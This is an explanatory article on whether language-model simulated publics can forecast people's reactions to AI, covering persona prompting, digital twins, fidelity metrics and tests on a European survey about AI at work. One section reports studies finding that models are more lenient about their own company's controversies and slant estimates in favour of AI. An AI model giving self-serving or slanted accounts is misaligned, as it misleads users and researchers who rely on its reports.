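# Can language-model simulated publics predict how people will react to AI?

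## What a simulated public is and what it would have to predict

A simulated public is a set of survey answers that a language model produces to represent a human population. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It fills in a questionnaire hundreds or thousands of times, usually in the role of a different person each time, and the researcher tallies the answers as if they had come from a poll. Researchers also use the terms "silicon samples" and "synthetic respondents". Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, prefer "synthetic responses" because the method involves no sampling and only estimates what a given set of people would say. They describe pollsters using such answers to test a questionnaire before it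 goes out and to fill gaps in human data. Some vendors sell "samples" with no human respondents, which Rothschild and colleagues consider particularly risky.

A company about to change how its chatbot behaves, or a ministry about to publish an AI policy, would like to know in advance how people will react, so these reactions are a natural thing to simulate. In June 2026 the Canadian government released a national AI strategy that promises free AI training for everyone. A few months later Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, had 3,200 simulated Canadians rate 20 of its policies, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and profiles from an international survey of adult skills. The simulated Canadians rated their support in the upper half of the scale 99.5% of the time, but when asked whether a policy would improve adults' understanding of AI, they answered in the upper half only 35.9%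 of the time. Das and colleagues present these answers as accounts of how people in various circumstances might reason, not as estimates of Canadian opinion. Using them as estimates would require knowing how closely they match real people's answers.

### Three ways of building one

The commonest method is persona prompting: asking a model to answer as a person described by traits such as age, education and party. For a benefits office that is thinking of installing a chatbot, the prompt might read:

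> You are a 46-year-old woman living in a mid-sized town. You left school at 18, work part-time in a shop, support no political party and receive housing benefit. Your local benefits office plans to let a chatbot answer questions about claims. What do you think of this plan, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support)? Reply with one number.

The researcher needs a long list of such people, usually taken from a census or an existing survey so that the mix of ages and incomes resembles the population. A script turns each row into a description, adds the question, sends the text to the model and stores the number it returns. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, did this with GPT-5.4 for 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They generated 30 stand-ins for each respondent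 and collected answers to 27 items on immigration and ethics. Each stand-in took about 20 seconds and cost one cent when they sent the questions in small batches, or 3 seconds and half a cent when they put the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. All 60,360 stand-ins cost roughly $600 by the slower method, so cost is rarely an obstacle.

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. The model gets the same question, but the prompt contains pages of what a particular 46-year-old woman has said instead of a few lines describing one. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a model the transcripts, about 6,500 words per person, and told it to imitate the speaker.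 Other twins are built from questionnaires alone. The public dataset Twin-2K-500, described in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), holds the answers of 2,058 people to 500 questions, with 88 questions set aside for testing. Researchers can check a twin's answers against those of the person it simulates. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this with members of the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, building each twin from answers given before 2023 and testing it on later ones. Twins do better than bare personas on many attitude questions, though not on everything.

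In direct distribution prediction, the researcher asks the model what percentage of a population would choose each answer, without simulating individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared this with persona prompting on 84 political questions and 20 demographic groups, using the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini. For persona prompting, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a random member of the group. It often gave the same answer all 20 times, so the simulated group showed no disagreement. Asking once for percentages avoids this problem. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) scores such predictions by adding up the absolute errors across the answer options and halving the sum, which gives the share of people assigned to the wrong answer. If 50% of people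 support the chatbot, 30% are neutral and 20% oppose it, and the model predicts 60%, 30% and 10%, the score is half of 10 + 0 + 10, or 10 points.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that when a model predicts only percentages, researchers can't ask simulated people follow-up questions or test whether a leaflet changes their minds. For reactions to AI, those responses may be the interesting part. Some designs combine personas with percentages. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each persona gives a probability for each answer, such as 30% for one and 70% for the other, and the researchers average these over all the personas.

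### Where the idea came from

Lisa Argyle and five colleagues proposed the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They thought the biases of language models could be useful, while most researchers at the time treated them as a uniform defect. If a model has learned how conservatives and liberals write, a suitable introduction in the prompt should make it write like either.

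The researchers used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that continued whatever text it was given. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a large academic election survey, and rewrote each one's traits, such as race, party and age, as a short first-person backstory. Each backstory stopped just before the speaker named a presidential candidate, and the researchers recorded which name GPT-3 predicted would come next. For the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, these predictions correlated with the respondents' reported votes at 0.90 or higher.

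"Out of One, Many" defines algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances inside a model match those in a human population. It sets four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. They should be able to infer the backstory given to the model from its answer. The answer should follow naturally from the backstory in content and tone. And the generated data should show the same patterns between traits, opinions and behaviour as human data do. All four criteria concern groups, and the paper did not set out to simulate specific individuals.

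The vote study is limited as evidence about reactions to AI, because American votes follow party closely and the backstories included party. Rothschild and colleagues also note that far more data exist on vote choice than on most things a survey might ask. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the team behind the vote study, offers guidelines for judging whether a model has succeeded or failed at a particular task and what can be inferred from the result.

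### What a forecaster might want to know

Public reaction to an AI system includes people's opinions and how they change, as well as whether people use the system, refuse it or protest. Suppose the benefits office serves a county of 100,000 adults, 20,000 of whom claim benefits, and plans to replace its telephone line with the chatbot as the first point of contact. At least four different forecasts could be useful to the office.

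One is the level of support, for example that 58% of adults in the county approve. Even this number depends on what people think the question is about, as the gap between support and expected effect in the Canadian simulation suggests, and on what they think the chatbot is. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of a language-model assistant for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, found that participants mistook a tool that only gave information for a system that decides claims, and worried as a result. A simulated respondent whose prompt correctly describes the tool in one line may not express that worry.

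The office might care more about differences between groups. The 58% could consist of 63% approval among the 80,000 people who don't claim benefits and 38% among the 20,000 who do. A simulation that predicted 58% for both groups would match the county's overall figure but overestimate approval among claimants, who are the chatbot's users, by 20 points. Real gaps of this kind exist. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for faster AI decisions on benefits. Claimants were less willing to accept AI than non-claimants, by up to 9 points according to an earlier version of the study, *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024). Non-claimants also overestimated how much claimants would accept, even when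 the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

A simulated public would also have to predict how much an announcement or a product feature changes people's answers. Suppose the office shows half of a random sample a notice promising that a caseworker will review every refusal, and approval is 66% among those who read it and 58% among the rest. The 8-point difference is a treatment effect, the difference that a message, policy or product makes to people's answers in a randomised experiment. Predicting the level of approval correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the effect correctly. A simulation that puts approval 10 points too high both with and without the notice still yields an effect of 8 points, because the error cancels. Another simulation could correctly predict 58% approval without the notice but wrongly predict the same 58% with it.

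Finally, the office may want to know what people will do, such as how many claimants will abandon the chat and queue at the counter, or how many will sign a petition. Attitudes are a loose guide to this, because a claimant who dislikes the chatbot may still use it daily if the telephone line has closed. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) found that people's intention to use government chatbots in Estonia was associated with how useful they thought the chatbots were and how much they trusted the technology, but it measured intention through survey answers. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, came closer to measuring behaviour when it asked about 5,000 British adults to use government web pages and recorded whether they engaged with a chatbot. BIT's slides, *External AI Chatbot Trial For presentations* (2024), report two results that asking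 people whether they like chatbots would have been unlikely to reveal: people who used the bot answered more questions about the pages correctly, but groups with access to a bot did worse overall than the group without one.

Protest is even harder to predict because it takes so few people. If 400 residents of the invented county organise against the chatbot, they are 0.4% of its adults, and a poll or simulation accurate to within one percentage point would miss them. They may still decide what happens to it. A press release from the German science news service idw on the study by Dong and colleagues describes how a city suspended an AI programme in its welfare system after mounting criticism from advocacy groups, legal scholars and researchers.

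### Measuring the match

Most comparisons of simulated and human answers use a few statistics. The table below shows invented data: five residents' answers to the 0-to-10 question about the chatbot, and three simulations of the same people. The "compressed" simulation keeps the residents in the right order but puts their answers closer together. The "shuffled" simulation contains exactly the human answers but assigns them to the wrong people. The "group average" simulation uses only whether each person claims benefits, and gives everyone their group's average answer.

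| Respondent | Claims benefits? | Human | Compressed | Shuffled | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Ben | no | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.67 |
| Cleo | no | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Dan | yes | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Eva | no | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5.67 |

*Mean bias* is the simulated average minus the human average. The human answers average 5 and the compressed ones average 6, so the compressed simulation has a bias of +1, which means it is too favourable by one point. The other two simulations have no mean bias.

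The *spread ratio* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average, and is the square root of the average squared distance. The human distances are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the average squared distance is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.83. The compressed answers have a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives a spread ratio of 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers are too uniform.

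*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation starts by multiplying each human answer's distance from the human average by the matching simulated answer's distance from the simulated average. For the compressed simulation, the products are 8, 2, 0, 2 and 8, which average 4. Dividing that by the product of the two standard deviations, 2.83 × 1.41, gives a perfect correlation of 1. For the shuffled simulation, the products are 8, −8, 0, −8 and 8, which add up to 0, so the correlation is 0. A perfect correlation does not mean the answers are correct, since the compressed simulation gets only Dan's exactly right.

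The *between-group ratio* is the standard deviation of the simulated group averages divided by that of the human group averages. With two groups, this equals the simulated gap divided by the human gap. Human claimants average 4 and non-claimants 5.67, a gap of 1.67. In the shuffled simulation the averages are 2 and 7, a gap of 5, so the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 means the simulation exaggerates group differences, and a ratio below 1 means it understates them.

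| Measure | Perfect score | Compressed | Shuffled | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Mean bias | 0 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Spread ratio | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Between-group ratio | 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

### Three kinds of validity

Each simulation has its merits, and the best choice depends on what the office wants it for. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, turn this observation into a framework with three kinds of validity and try it out on a European survey about AI. Predictive validity is agreement between each person's simulated and real answers. Distributional validity is agreement between the simulated and real answers as a whole, whoever gave them, in average, spread and shape. Substantive validity means that an analyst would find the same relationships in the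 simulated data as in the human data, such as which groups differ, by how much, and which traits go with support.

In the example, the compressed simulation comes closest to predictive validity, but its errors of up to three points show why correlation should not be the only test. The shuffled simulation has perfect distributional validity. A common measure of this is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for the shuffled answers and 1.4 points for the compressed ones. Yet an official who used the shuffled data to see how claimants differ from everyone else would find a gap three times too large. The group-average simulation reproduces that gap exactly, but all its claimants give the same answer.

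There is a mathematical reason why these virtues pull apart. Write Y for people's answers and X for what the simulation knows about them. The total variance of the answers (the square of the standard deviation) then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The first part is variation between the averages of different kinds of people, and the second is variation among people of the same kind. In the example, X is only whether someone claims benefits, and the human variance of 8 splits into 0.67 between the two groups and 7.33 within them. A forecaster who wants the smallest squared error for each person should guess the group average every time, which removes the 7.33. The spread ratio then drops to 0.29, although the forecaster has made no mistake. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues conclude that compression is not by itself evidence of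 failure. It becomes a failure when someone reads the output as a measure of how divided the public is. Adding random variation would restore the spread, but it would increase the error about each person, and the added variation might not resemble real disagreement.

Richer descriptions include more of what makes people differ, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Park and colleagues likewise warn that their twins can predict each person's answers well and still make the sample too uniform and its attitudes too tightly linked.

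D'Ecclesiis and colleagues refuse to combine the three kinds of validity into a single score, because a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another that the user needs. The benefits office needs a small mean bias to predict the level of support, and accurate group averages and a between-group ratio near 1 to predict differences between groups. Reproducing a single survey well can't validate the other two forecasts, because the survey doesn't compare people before and after a change or record what they do. Testing a predicted treatment effect requires a randomised experiment on real people, and testing a prediction about abandoned chats requires the chatbot's logs.

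## Reasons to expect a model to track public reaction, and reasons to expect it to miss

### The case for prediction

Much of the text that a language model learns from contains people's opinions. Forum threads, product reviews, letters to newspapers and reports on old polls record which kinds of people hold which views, and how they reacted when a phone company changed its terms or a council closed a library. A model that predicts such text well must have learned some of these patterns. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which compares models' estimates with polls from the 2024 American presidential election, suggests that training text may offer a broader sample of public sentiment than telephone polls or survey panels do.

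People's answers to some survey questions also help predict their answers to others. A claimant who trusts the benefits office and likes banking online will probably tolerate the office's chatbot. Some psychologists argue that answers to different questions are correlated largely because the questions mean similar things. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) cites work by Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues that explained 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire from its wording alone. If opinions are that closely related, a model can predict reactions to benefits chatbots from what people say about call centres, automation and the government, even if it has never seen a survey question about those chatbots.

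There is good evidence that models do something of this kind. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave four language models detailed profiles of more than 10,000 working-age Europeans and had them answer questions about AI. For comparison, they trained conventional statistical programs on thousands of real answers to the same questions. Predictions from the best of these programs correlated 0.50 to 0.54 with people's answers, depending on the topic. The best language model on each topic reached 0.37 to 0.40, roughly three-quarters as high, without any answers to learn from. *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) likewise found trained programs only slightly more accurate than language models that hadn't been trained on survey answers. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reported that language models predicted Chileans' answers to questions about trust with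 more than 90% accuracy, although the results varied a lot from question to question.

Some of the favourable evidence concerns products. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a test on 57 consumer surveys in which GPT-4o's answers reached about 90% of the attainable correlation with human answers. It also cites a laptop study in which the older GPT-3.5 valued extra storage and memory at 64% to 90% of what people would pay.

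### What traits leave out

A correlation of 0.5 is respectable for survey data, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. The law of total variance shows how much. Its first part is the variance of f = E[Y | X], the average answer (Y) of people with the same traits (X). A perfect average-predictor gives everyone exactly f. Whatever the traits leave unexplained has no correlation with f, so the covariance of Y and f equals the variance of f. Therefore:

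$$\mathrm{corr}(Y, f) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{SD}(Y)\,\mathrm{SD}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(f)}{\mathrm{SD}(Y)}$$

The right-hand side is the spread ratio. If the best prediction from traits correlates 0.5 with opinion, its spread ratio is also 0.5, and traits account for only a quarter of the variance (0.5 squared). This is why the correlation and spread ratio were both 0.29 in the group-average simulation of the five residents. The strongest statistical programs in the European study nearly follow this rule, with correlations of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.54 and spread ratios of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.55, respectively.

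The missing spread matters most at the extremes. Suppose the answers of the county's 100,000 adults form a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. About 2,300 people then score below 1, and they are the most likely to protest. If the averages also form a bell curve, the perfect average-predictor's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and place about three people below 1.

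Drawing each person's answer at random from the answers that similar people give restores the spread but makes individual predictions less accurate. By the same arithmetic, even if the model gets that distribution right, the simulated answers correlate only 0.25 with those of the real individuals, and the average squared error doubles, from 0.75 to 1.5 times the variance of the human answers. Giving everyone the county average would produce a smaller error, equal to the variance.

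Both calculations assume that the model gets the averages right, but it may give too much weight to the traits in the prompt. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models descriptions of American survey respondents that included each person's party. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated answers as in the human ones. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated answers as in the human ones. The most extreme results came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model in the study, so greater capability doesn't seem to fix the problem.

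### What instruction tuning does to disagreement

A language model fresh from its first round of training, called a base model, only continues text. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant that follows requests and company rules, partly by rewarding the answers that raters prefer. In the standard form of this reward training, the ideal probability of an answer y after tuning is

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

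where p(y) is the base model's probability, r(y) is the reward and β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the base model. Suppose a base model has 55% of residents supporting the chatbot and 45% opposing it. If raters like the supportive answer enough to multiply its weight by ten, the split becomes 5.5 to 0.45, or 92% to 8%. The raters never set out to misrepresent the county. They only preferred one kind of answer, and the minority nearly vanished.

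Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SIMBENCH*, looked for this effect in a benchmark of 20 datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries. The tasks include opinion polls, personality tests, gambles and moral dilemmas. For each question, 45 models had to predict what share of a group chose each option. The score compares a model's error with the error of an even guess, which gives every option the same share:

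$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of an even guess}}\right)$$

The error is again the share of people assigned to the wrong answer. In the earlier example, residents split 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model was off by 10 points. Guessing an even split would be off by 16.7 points. The model's error is 40% smaller, so it scores 40. The best model in SimBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, scored 40.80. Ten of the 45 models did worse than an even guess.

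Performance varies widely between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on a set of American opinion polls, 5.5 on choices between gambles, and −38 on Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. For an office that wants to know what claimants will do, the weak results on choices are more worrying than the overall score.

Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Where people nearly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as answers became more divided (r = −0.942), and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (answers are spread evenly). On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The county's 58% approval would have an entropy of 0.98, far past that point. The correlation is between averages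 of many questions, so single questions will stray further from the line.

Tuning still helps on balance. Hu and colleagues estimate that it adds 6.46 points, probably by improving instruction-following, and takes away 1.74 by narrowing the answers. The results also depend heavily on what the office asks the model to do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found this using 59 questions about the economy from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The study had three base models and their tuned versions play individual respondents, and separately asked each model for percentages. The table shows the average share of people that each method assigned to the wrong answer. Guessing an even split among the answers gives an error of 27.1%.

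| Model family | Playing people: base | Playing people: tuned | Giving percentages: base | Giving percentages: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

When tuned models played individuals, they did much worse than an even guess, and making their output more random didn't fix it. Two of the three still gave more accurate percentages than their base versions. Tuned models therefore keep much of the information about disagreement but fail to reproduce it when they play individuals. Grief-Albert and colleagues suspect that a tuned model plays a helpful assistant who is playing a voter, which would make all the voters more alike. They also mention a simpler explanation, that tuning makes outputs less varied, and they can't tell from their data which is right. *BehaviorBench*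 (2026) also found, on nine other tasks, that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they gave percentages than when they role-played.

SimBench's published scores only cover models up to 2025. Newer models may do better, since scores rose with model size and, across eight models, correlated 0.94 with results on a test of knowledge-heavy reasoning. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference. Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, for percentages, and its error was 14.2%, which is a score of 48 under SimBench's formula. This is weak evidence of progress because it comes from a single survey on the economy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 67 on SimBench's American polls.

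### Remembering a poll and forecasting one

Most tests of simulated publics use existing surveys, whose results may be in the model's training data. An obvious example is the 2017 German election, on which *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) tests its models. Gong and colleagues used a 2022 survey and could not rule out that summaries of it were in GPT-4o-mini's training data, which extends to October 2023.

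In an earlier version of *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) argue that memorisation explains little of their results. Most of their data sit in statistical files that web crawlers can't read as ordinary text. Even a model trained on those files would have to add up individual answers to get the result for a group such as women in Slovakia. The best models also scored only about 60 on the American polls most likely to be in the training text, when memorised answers should score nearly 100. These are good arguments against wholesale copying, but they don't rule out partial memorisation of headline percentages from press reports, which would raise a score without making it perfect.

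A stricter test compares cases from before and after the model's training cutoff. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) does this for a different task, guessing the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Anthropic's Haiku model was right for 82.6% of voters who registered before its cutoff and 81.5% of those who registered after it, so it can't have relied much on memorized records. Memorization was harder to rule out in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), because three of its four models had cutoffs after the survey was published. The study therefore checked whether the predictions for each country were suspiciously exact, and tested the effect of removing or altering information in the prompt.

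A model may have seen human answers published even after its stated training cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a report on a physics olympiad, points out that the cutoff date usually refers to the first stage of training, and that companies can add later material during tuning. A prediction is entirely safe from this problem only if researchers record it before anyone has published the human answers.

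A model can still forecast well from memory when attitudes change slowly, as they do with online banking. If it can reproduce last year's poll, it will be nearly right about this year's. No earlier poll exists for a new AI product, and the events that shape its reception may be recent. Suppose a chatbot in the neighbouring county leaked claimants' bank details last month. A model with an earlier cutoff can take account of the leak only if the researcher mentions it in the prompt, and the model then has to estimate how far the news has moved opinion. SimBench can't test that skill, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because each of its datasets is a snapshot. It is also unclear which year's public a model simulates. The Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, while their models were trained on text up to 2024 or 2025.

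### Matching the wording

If question wording explains much of the pattern in people's answers, a model could do well on a survey without understanding its subject. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tested this in October 2026 with two transport surveys, one on automated vehicles (500 respondents) and one on light electric vehicles (426). They gave three language models 20% (about four answers), 50% or 80% of each person's answers and asked them to predict the rest.

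The rival method, which was deliberately simple, turns every possible answer into a sentence by combining a phrase such as "I think that I agree" with the statement in question. A program converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. To fill in a missing answer, the method picks the option whose embedding is closest to that of something the person has already said.

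All three language models beat this method at every setting on automated vehicles, but none clearly beat it on light electric vehicles when only four answers were known. There, the models also lost their advantage in reproducing which answers go together. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human pattern, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.94 on automated vehicles, and the better of two versions of the simple method scored 0.74. On light electric vehicles, the scores were 0.91 and 0.95. When half of the answers were known, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna again did better than the simple method on light electric vehicles.

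Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models did better on automated vehicles partly because that dataset is freely available online and many researchers have studied the topic. The other dataset is unpublished and its topic is more obscure. With only two surveys, we can't tell whether the models had memorized the data or had learned more about the subject. In either case, a survey about a new AI product would resemble the one on which they struggled.

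Similar wording is a poor guide to how people will answer when their interests diverge. "The chatbot would save the office time" and "The chatbot would save me time" are worded almost identically, but a claimant who expects to spend an hour correcting the chatbot's mistakes may agree with the first and reject the second. Models in the experiment usually did better than a method based on wording alone, so the result doesn't show that they always fall back on wording. It does show that a researcher should run that simpler method alongside the model before crediting the model with an understanding of the public.

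### An AI product that predicts opinions about AI

A language model is an AI product, and its maker has trained it in how to talk about AI. That training might affect how it simulates people's reactions to AI, a problem that wouldn't arise with a topic like bus routes. If this hypothesis is right, the bias could go in either direction. A model that has learned to be upbeat and helpful might simulate a public that is fonder of AI than the real one, while a model that has learned to mention risks and recommend human oversight might simulate a public that is more worried.

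Some findings suggest that models would be too enthusiastic about AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries for American jobs. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the real difference between the paired jobs was 2.7%. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and certificates awarded by AI programmes, by 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models favoured AI in both tests, so averaging the answers of several companies' models would not remove the bias. Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a survey-based study by Ljubisa Bojic and colleagues in which models were more positive than people about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with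 abilities as broad as a human's.

However, a bias in a model's own estimates need not carry over to its portrayals of other people. A model that overestimates AI salaries may still convincingly imitate a claimant who hates chatbots. The European study by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues asked four models to portray people, and all four made workers more negative about specific uses of AI at work than real workers were. This is evidence against a simple bias in AI's favour.

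The evidence that models favour their own makers is firmer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient about their own company's controversies than other models were. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect was modest. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favour for their own company and complete disfavour for the others. Again, the models were giving their own opinions rather than playing members of the public.

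Tuning may shift a model's opinions without anyone intending it. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base and tuned models from seven developers and found that tuning had shifted geopolitical views towards the developer's own country or region in six cases. In controlled experiments, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that tuning amplifies whatever imbalance of opinion the training text already contains. If most writing about AI in that text is enthusiastic, tuning could make a model even more enthusiastic, while a large share of alarming news stories could have the opposite effect.

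A direct test would need human answers about AI and about comparable non-AI technologies, along with base and tuned versions of the same model. Suppose tuning raises the mean bias from +0.3 to +0.8 points on AI questions and from +0.2 to +0.4 on the others. General agreeableness could account for 0.2 of the 0.5-point rise on AI questions. The remaining 0.3 would be specific to AI and would support the hypothesis. If bias rose equally on both kinds of question, the error would not be specific to AI.

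The answer matters most when comparing reactions to different AI systems. A constant bias towards chatbots cancels out if the benefits office compares approval with and without a promise of human review. But if the office compares two suppliers' chatbots and one supplier's model runs the simulation, any bias towards that supplier would look like a difference in public opinion.

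## Tests on what people think about AI

The simplest way to test whether models misrepresent opinion about AI is to give them an AI survey that real people have already answered. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues did this for the whole European Union, and their results show where simulated answers are close to the real ones and where they are badly wrong.

### Workers in 27 countries

In April and May 2024, interviewers for the European Commission asked people in all 27 member states about AI and the future of work, in a survey with the title Special Eurobarometer 554. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues kept people aged 18 to 65 who were not retired and had answered the relevant questions. They grouped 18 questions into three indices:

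- **General views** (5 questions, 10,935 people): whether recent digital technologies, including AI, are good for the economy, society, people's quality of life and social security benefits, and whether robots and AI are a good thing because they help people with jobs and chores.
- **Effects at work** (5 questions, 12,583 people): for example, whether AI speeds up tasks, makes accurate decisions and is necessary for boring jobs.
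- **Concrete uses** (8 questions, the same 12,583 people): how people feel about employers using such technologies for purposes that include selecting job applicants, planning shifts, improving safety, monitoring workers and firing them automatically.

Each index is a person's average answer on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most favourable.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues then wrote a profile of each respondent with 19 traits, including country, age, occupation, money troubles, views of the European Union and exposure to AI at work. The profiles left out the answers that the models had to predict. Each model received a profile and the full questionnaire in a single prompt and answered as that person. The researchers chose the four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, partly for cost and speed, so stronger models might do better.

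The table shows each model's mean bias and spread ratio on the three indices.

| Model | General views: bias | Spread | Effects at work: bias | Spread | Concrete uses: bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.07 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.54 | −0.26 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | 0.85 | +0.07 | 0.79 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.01 | 0.78 | +0.15 | 0.71 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
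| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.18 | 1.33 | −0.42 | 0.97 | −0.69 | 0.56 |

On general views of AI, GPT and Gemini came within 0.02 points of the real average of about 2.89. GPT also reproduced 85% of the real spread, more than any of the trained statistical programs, which reproduced about half. Three of the four models gave the right answer on whether working-age Europeans are broadly positive about AI, and Grok's answer was nearly right.

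On concrete uses, all four models were too negative. A bias of −0.26 matters because most answers lie within a narrow range. Real workers averaged about 2.38, just below the midpoint of 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.65. If both real and simulated answers follow a bell curve, about 43% of real workers were more favourable than unfavourable, compared with 23% of simulated workers for GPT, 10% for Gemini, 6% for Claude and 1% for Grok. An employer who relied on any of these models would expect far more hostility than the survey found. Claude's bias is slightly smaller than GPT's, but Claude puts fewer workers above the midpoint because its answers vary so little.

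It is unclear why the models were too negative. The caution that companies train into them may carry over into the people they simulate. Or most of the text about these practices may come from critics, since workers who are content with an automated shift plan have little reason to write about it. The study used no base models or questions about other technologies, so it can't separate the two explanations. The index also combines uses that people probably see very differently, such as improving safety and automatic firing. Much of the bias could come from an error on firing alone, and the result would then be of little use to a company that sells shift-planning software.

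Running the models again would not have helped. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues repeated the simulation for GPT, Gemini and Grok with both less and more randomness in the output. Individual answers changed somewhat, but no average moved by more than about 0.02 points.

### Predicting the individual worker

The models' correlations with individual answers, up to 0.40, overstate their accuracy because correlation is unaffected when predictions are consistently too high or too low. The average squared error includes these errors, and a useful benchmark for it is the error from predicting the real average for every worker. That equals the variance of the real answers, which is about 0.34 for general views, 0.36 for effects at work and 0.43 for concrete uses.

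| Method | General views | Effects at work | Concrete uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a trained statistical program) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Claude | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gemini | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Grok | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Real average for everyone | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

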